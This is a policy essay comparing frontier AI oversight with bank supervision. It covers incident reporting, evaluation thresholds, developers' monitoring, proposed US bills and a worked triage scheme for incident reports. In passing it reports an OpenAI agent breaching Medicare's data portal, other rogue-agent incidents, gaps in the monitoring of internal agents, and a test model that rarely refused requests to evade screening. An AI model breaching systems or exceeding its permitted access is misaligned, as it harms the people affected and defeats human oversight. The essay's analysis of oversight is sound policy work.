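In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

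No tool at an Australian regulator could have flagged the breach in June, because no regulator had the record. A duty to report would have helped more than a better algorithm. The portal's owner may have had its own logs, but those would have helped only if somebody acted on them. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that in a simulated attack by the US cyber security agency, a water company quickly spotted and stopped the intruders, while a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts.

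Even the figures that developers choose to publish can change. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent. OpenAI changed this to 2 per cent within about two hours and later changed it back, according to archived copies that Fortune (2026) examined. There may be an innocent explanation for each change. But a bank that revises a supervisory return has to resubmit it, so the supervisor has both versions, whereas readers of the announcement had to rely on somebody having saved the page.

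A government could fix much of this with a law requiring test results in a standard format and incident reports within days. Records of use would be harder to standardise because they differ between a chatbot and an agent that controls a computer.

### Few companies and few known outcomes

The study of Brazilian bank supervision covered 1,285 lenders, but perhaps only three to six American companies, and a few elsewhere, work at the most advanced level of AI. Nobody can train a risk score on so few firms, or learn much by comparing one with its peers when all of them are changing quickly.

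Human supervision is easier, though, when there are only a few companies. An authority can give each company its own team, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks, and doesn't need an algorithm to choose which companies to visit. AI tools would be more useful for sorting through the millions of agent runs in each company's records.

Financial tools also learn from problems that recur and eventually come to light. Borrowers default every month, and analysts have labelled many past trades as spoofing. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A checklist could be written from 19 cases, but they are far too few to train a reliable model.

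Attempts to misuse AI for fraud or hacking are much more common, so a tool for detecting them can learn from examples as FINRA's models do, subject to the same problem of low base rates. The disasters that most worry governments have no examples at all. A clean record says little about them. If an event has never happened in n independent trials, the highest yearly probability that is still reasonably consistent with the record (at 95 per cent confidence) is about

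3 / n

Five companies working for five years without a catastrophe give 25 company-years, so the record is compatible with a risk as high as 3 / 25, or 12 per cent per company each year. The true risk may be far lower, but the record isn't enough to establish that. If the models were becoming more capable, past years would be even less informative about the next one.

### Thresholds without settled definitions

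Banks and supervisors broadly agree on what a default is. International rules generally treat a borrower as in default when a significant payment is 90 days late. Lenders can dispute borderline cases, but both sides know what a credit-risk model is supposed to predict.

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability against a threshold it defines itself, called "Critical". A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Whether a model meets either test depends on what counts as "hardened". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security evaluator Irregular, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The same model broke into AISI's hardened network in every finished run. Both findings may be correct,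 because the two evaluators built different targets and there is no shared standard for how hard a target must be.

Tests also become outdated. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an Italian commentary, notes that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. A rule that set its limit at 80 per cent would have treated the same model as dangerous on one version and acceptable on the other. An authority's rules could specify who updates the test and how often, much as supervisors revise the formula for large banks' extra capital. But the test would need updating every few months, while the Basel Committee takes years to revise its formula.

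### Acting in time

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the power to act but used it too slowly. AISI and CAISI have no power to stop a release, even if they find something alarming. The AI Office can stop one, although its powers are only a few months old.

Acting late may also do more lasting damage in AI than in finance. When a bank fails, the authorities can close it, repay insured depositors and sell what is left. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments may be unable to undo the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training it might take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it, and nobody can easily prove that a company has deleted every copy. Barnett works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of more advanced AI, and the argument assumes that catastrophically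 dangerous models are possible. But the difficulty of proving that every copy has been deleted applies to any model whose weights have leaked.

An authority would therefore need some of its information before or during training. Most testing now happens shortly before release, when a company may already have been using the model internally for weeks.

### Developers' monitoring and banks' suspicion reports

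Banks must look for suspicious transactions and report them, and similar reports give Britain's FCA most of its market-abuse leads. AI developers already do the monitoring part of this work. OpenAI says it monitors all of its agents' activity, including their written reasoning. For accounts it considers higher risk, it limits help with hacking more strictly and gives its monitoring systems more context, much as a bank watches a risky customer more closely.

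Developers mostly lack the legal duties that make the banking system work. A bank must report its suspicions to an authority and can be fined for poor monitoring. Developers also have less reason to report promptly, because a bank usually reports a customer, while a developer whose own agent misbehaves has to report itself. When METR tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in 2026, it found gaps.

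This part of the comparison nevertheless holds better than most. An authority could require developers to monitor, set reporting deadlines and send inspectors to test the monitoring with planted cases. It could do this without collecting everybody's conversations or owning a better detection model than the companies do.

### Who should do the overseeing

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes something close to bank supervision. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. At first they might do little more than spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious dangers, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence.

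The main argument for supervision is that nobody yet knows what the right rules are. A detailed rule written today may be obsolete in a year, whereas a supervisor can learn and adjust. Supervisors could also see how companies use models they haven't released, which no test at release would reveal. Supervision also works rather well where the financial comparison is weak, because people with access to a company can do their work without thousands of similar companies or labelled cases.

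Wills accepts that supervisors may become too deferential, use their discretion arbitrarily, hold back useful products or attract hackers with the secrets they collect, and that companies may not know how to comply. The case of Silicon Valley Bank suggests that supervisors may also use their discretion to delay acting. A law could reduce this risk by requiring a written decision within a fixed time after a serious finding.

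Ball doubts that a central government regulator could keep up, and therefore prefers the voluntary private certifiers described earlier. These certifiers would oversee the whole company instead of each model, because a definition of "advanced model" soon goes out of date. Financial authorities' slow adoption of AI supports this doubt about government.

Private evaluators can move fast. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. An early version with some outer safeguards switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an update that refused them all, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Versions with the full safeguards had refused such requests throughout. SecureBio finished testing on 13 November, and OpenAI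 released the model on 17 November.

Few public authorities would be likely to complete that work in 18 days. But OpenAI chose to give SecureBio access and to fix the fault. The case shows that outside experts can help a willing developer, not what they would achieve with an unwilling one, which could decline to join under Ball's scheme.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark would remove that choice. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. The government would set the results it wants, and the private regulators would compete to find the best ways to achieve them. A regulator that failed to achieve them could lose its licence. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

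The attraction of private regulators is that elected governments would decide how safe AI must be, while specialists would work out how to check. But this depends on governments being able to measure the results. A government could compare two private regulators by the amount of fraud committed with the help of the AI systems they oversee. It couldn't compare them by the number of catastrophes if neither has had any, so a careless regulator with low fees would look as good as a careful one. Something similar happened before 2008, when issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the highest ratings proved badly wrong.

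Others are more concerned with which steps to automate than with who does the overseeing. Baig and colleagues think people might need to automate safety research if AI development becomes too fast for them to keep up, but that this requires reliable measures of how well models do the parts that are hard to check. By the same principle, a government supervisor or private certifier could automate a step once a tool meets a standard fixed in advance.

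A strict standard for these tools could leave an authority worse off. If half of the reports would otherwise go unread for lack of time, a mediocre tool that puts the worrying ones first may be better than no tool. The standard should therefore be lower for a tool that sorts reports than for one that approves models, where a mistake takes effect without human review.

### The bills before Congress

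As of 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would therefore give the government the power to act that CAISI, which is also in the Commerce Department, lacks. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

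| Proposal | Distinctive features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Wills wants, since evaluators inside a company could learn about models long before release. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than three weeks of outside biological testing before going on sale. The MONITOR Act would give the regulator a clear point at which to decide, as when a supervisor approves a bank's risk model, but approval at release comes too late for dangers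 that arise while a company uses a model internally.

The draft SAFE AI Act's liability rule applies when a model does something unintended, so it doesn't conflict with Ball's plan, which protects developers from lawsuits when customers misuse a model. More liability could make a voluntary scheme more attractive if Congress extended the protection to developers that joined, because companies have little reason to accept oversight in exchange for protection from lawsuits they don't expect to lose.

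Licensed private oversight is also in dispute. A government could remove a lenient evaluator by revoking its licence, but the bill Anthropic had been circulating in October would not have required outside evaluators to hold one.

### A triage tool for incident reports

Whichever system a government chooses, the regulator will have to read incident reports. Suppose it receives 2,000 a year from developers, their customers and the public, and that 80 of them describe serious incidents. Each report takes six hours to review fully. The staff have 3,000 hours a year for this work, enough to review 500 reports, so they want a tool to help choose which ones.

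A standard form records the model's version, what the model did, what it had permission to do, who was affected, when the developer noticed and what the developer has changed. At first the regulator has no past outcomes to train a model on, so it uses a language model only to extract these facts from the attachments, and ranks the reports by written rules. Two analysts grade each fully reviewed report separately, then discuss their disagreements and revise their grades. In the TASTE study, discussing disagreements and selecting confident judgements together raised agreement from 53 to 68 per cent. After a year or two, the regulator can use the grades as training examples.

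The regulator also needs to know how many incidents nobody reports. Suppose that, for break-ins by AI agents, developers report 60 incidents and victims report 50, of which 30 are the same. If the two groups report independently, then

estimated total = (developers' reports × victims' reports) / matches = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

The regulator knows of 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 incidents, so about 20 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both sides are more likely to notice large incidents, which produces more matches than independent reporting would. If developers' reports fell while victims' reports held steady, the regulator would have reason to inspect the developers' monitoring.

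A full review costs about €600 in staff time. If overlooking a serious incident costs €60,000 on average, a review is worthwhile when the chance that the report is serious exceeds 1 per cent (600 / 60,000). Suppose the tool selects 440 reports and finds 68 of the 80 serious ones. The other 12 are among the 1,560 reports it didn't select, a rate of about 0.8 per cent. That is slightly below 1 per cent, so the tool's cut-off is about right.

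If overlooking an incident cost €600,000, every report with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of describing one would deserve a full review. That could mean nearly all of them, which would take up to 12,000 hours, four times what the staff have. Adjusting the tool would not solve this shortage, so the regulator should show the calculation to whoever sets its budget. Some reports should get a full review whatever their score, such as reports that someone died or that a model got around the limits on its access.

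There are few enough reports for people to look at all of them, which is impossible in market surveillance. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,560 unselected reports takes 260 hours. The manager mixes in 40 of the selected reports without saying which, so that readers can't assume everything in the pile is harmless. If readers send 15 of the unselected reports for full review and six of those are serious, the regulator finds 74 of the 80 serious reports. The total time is just under 3,000 hours.

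A fair test compares the tool with the same staff working without it. Spending ten minutes on each of the 2,000 reports would take them 333 hours and leave time for 444 full reviews. If they found 60 serious incidents this way, the tool would add 14, but if they found 75, using the tool would mean finding one fewer. The regulator can learn which method finds more by running both on the same batch of old reports.

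Every selected report also needs a named official and a deadline. If nobody has opened it within two working days, it should go to the executive responsible for the tool. Otherwise the regulator could fail in the same way as the organisation in the simulated cyber attack, which had the alerts but didn't act on them.

The regulator prepares to change models or work without one. It runs an open-weight model on its own computers, which also avoids relying on a company whose incidents it reviews. It stores the extracted facts, the analysts' grades and the ranking rules in formats that other software can read. Twice a year, staff run 200 old reports through a different model and review every case where the two models' results differ. They also practice working without any model. About 38 reports arrive each week, so at ten minutes each, staff could read them all without the tool in a little over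 six hours.
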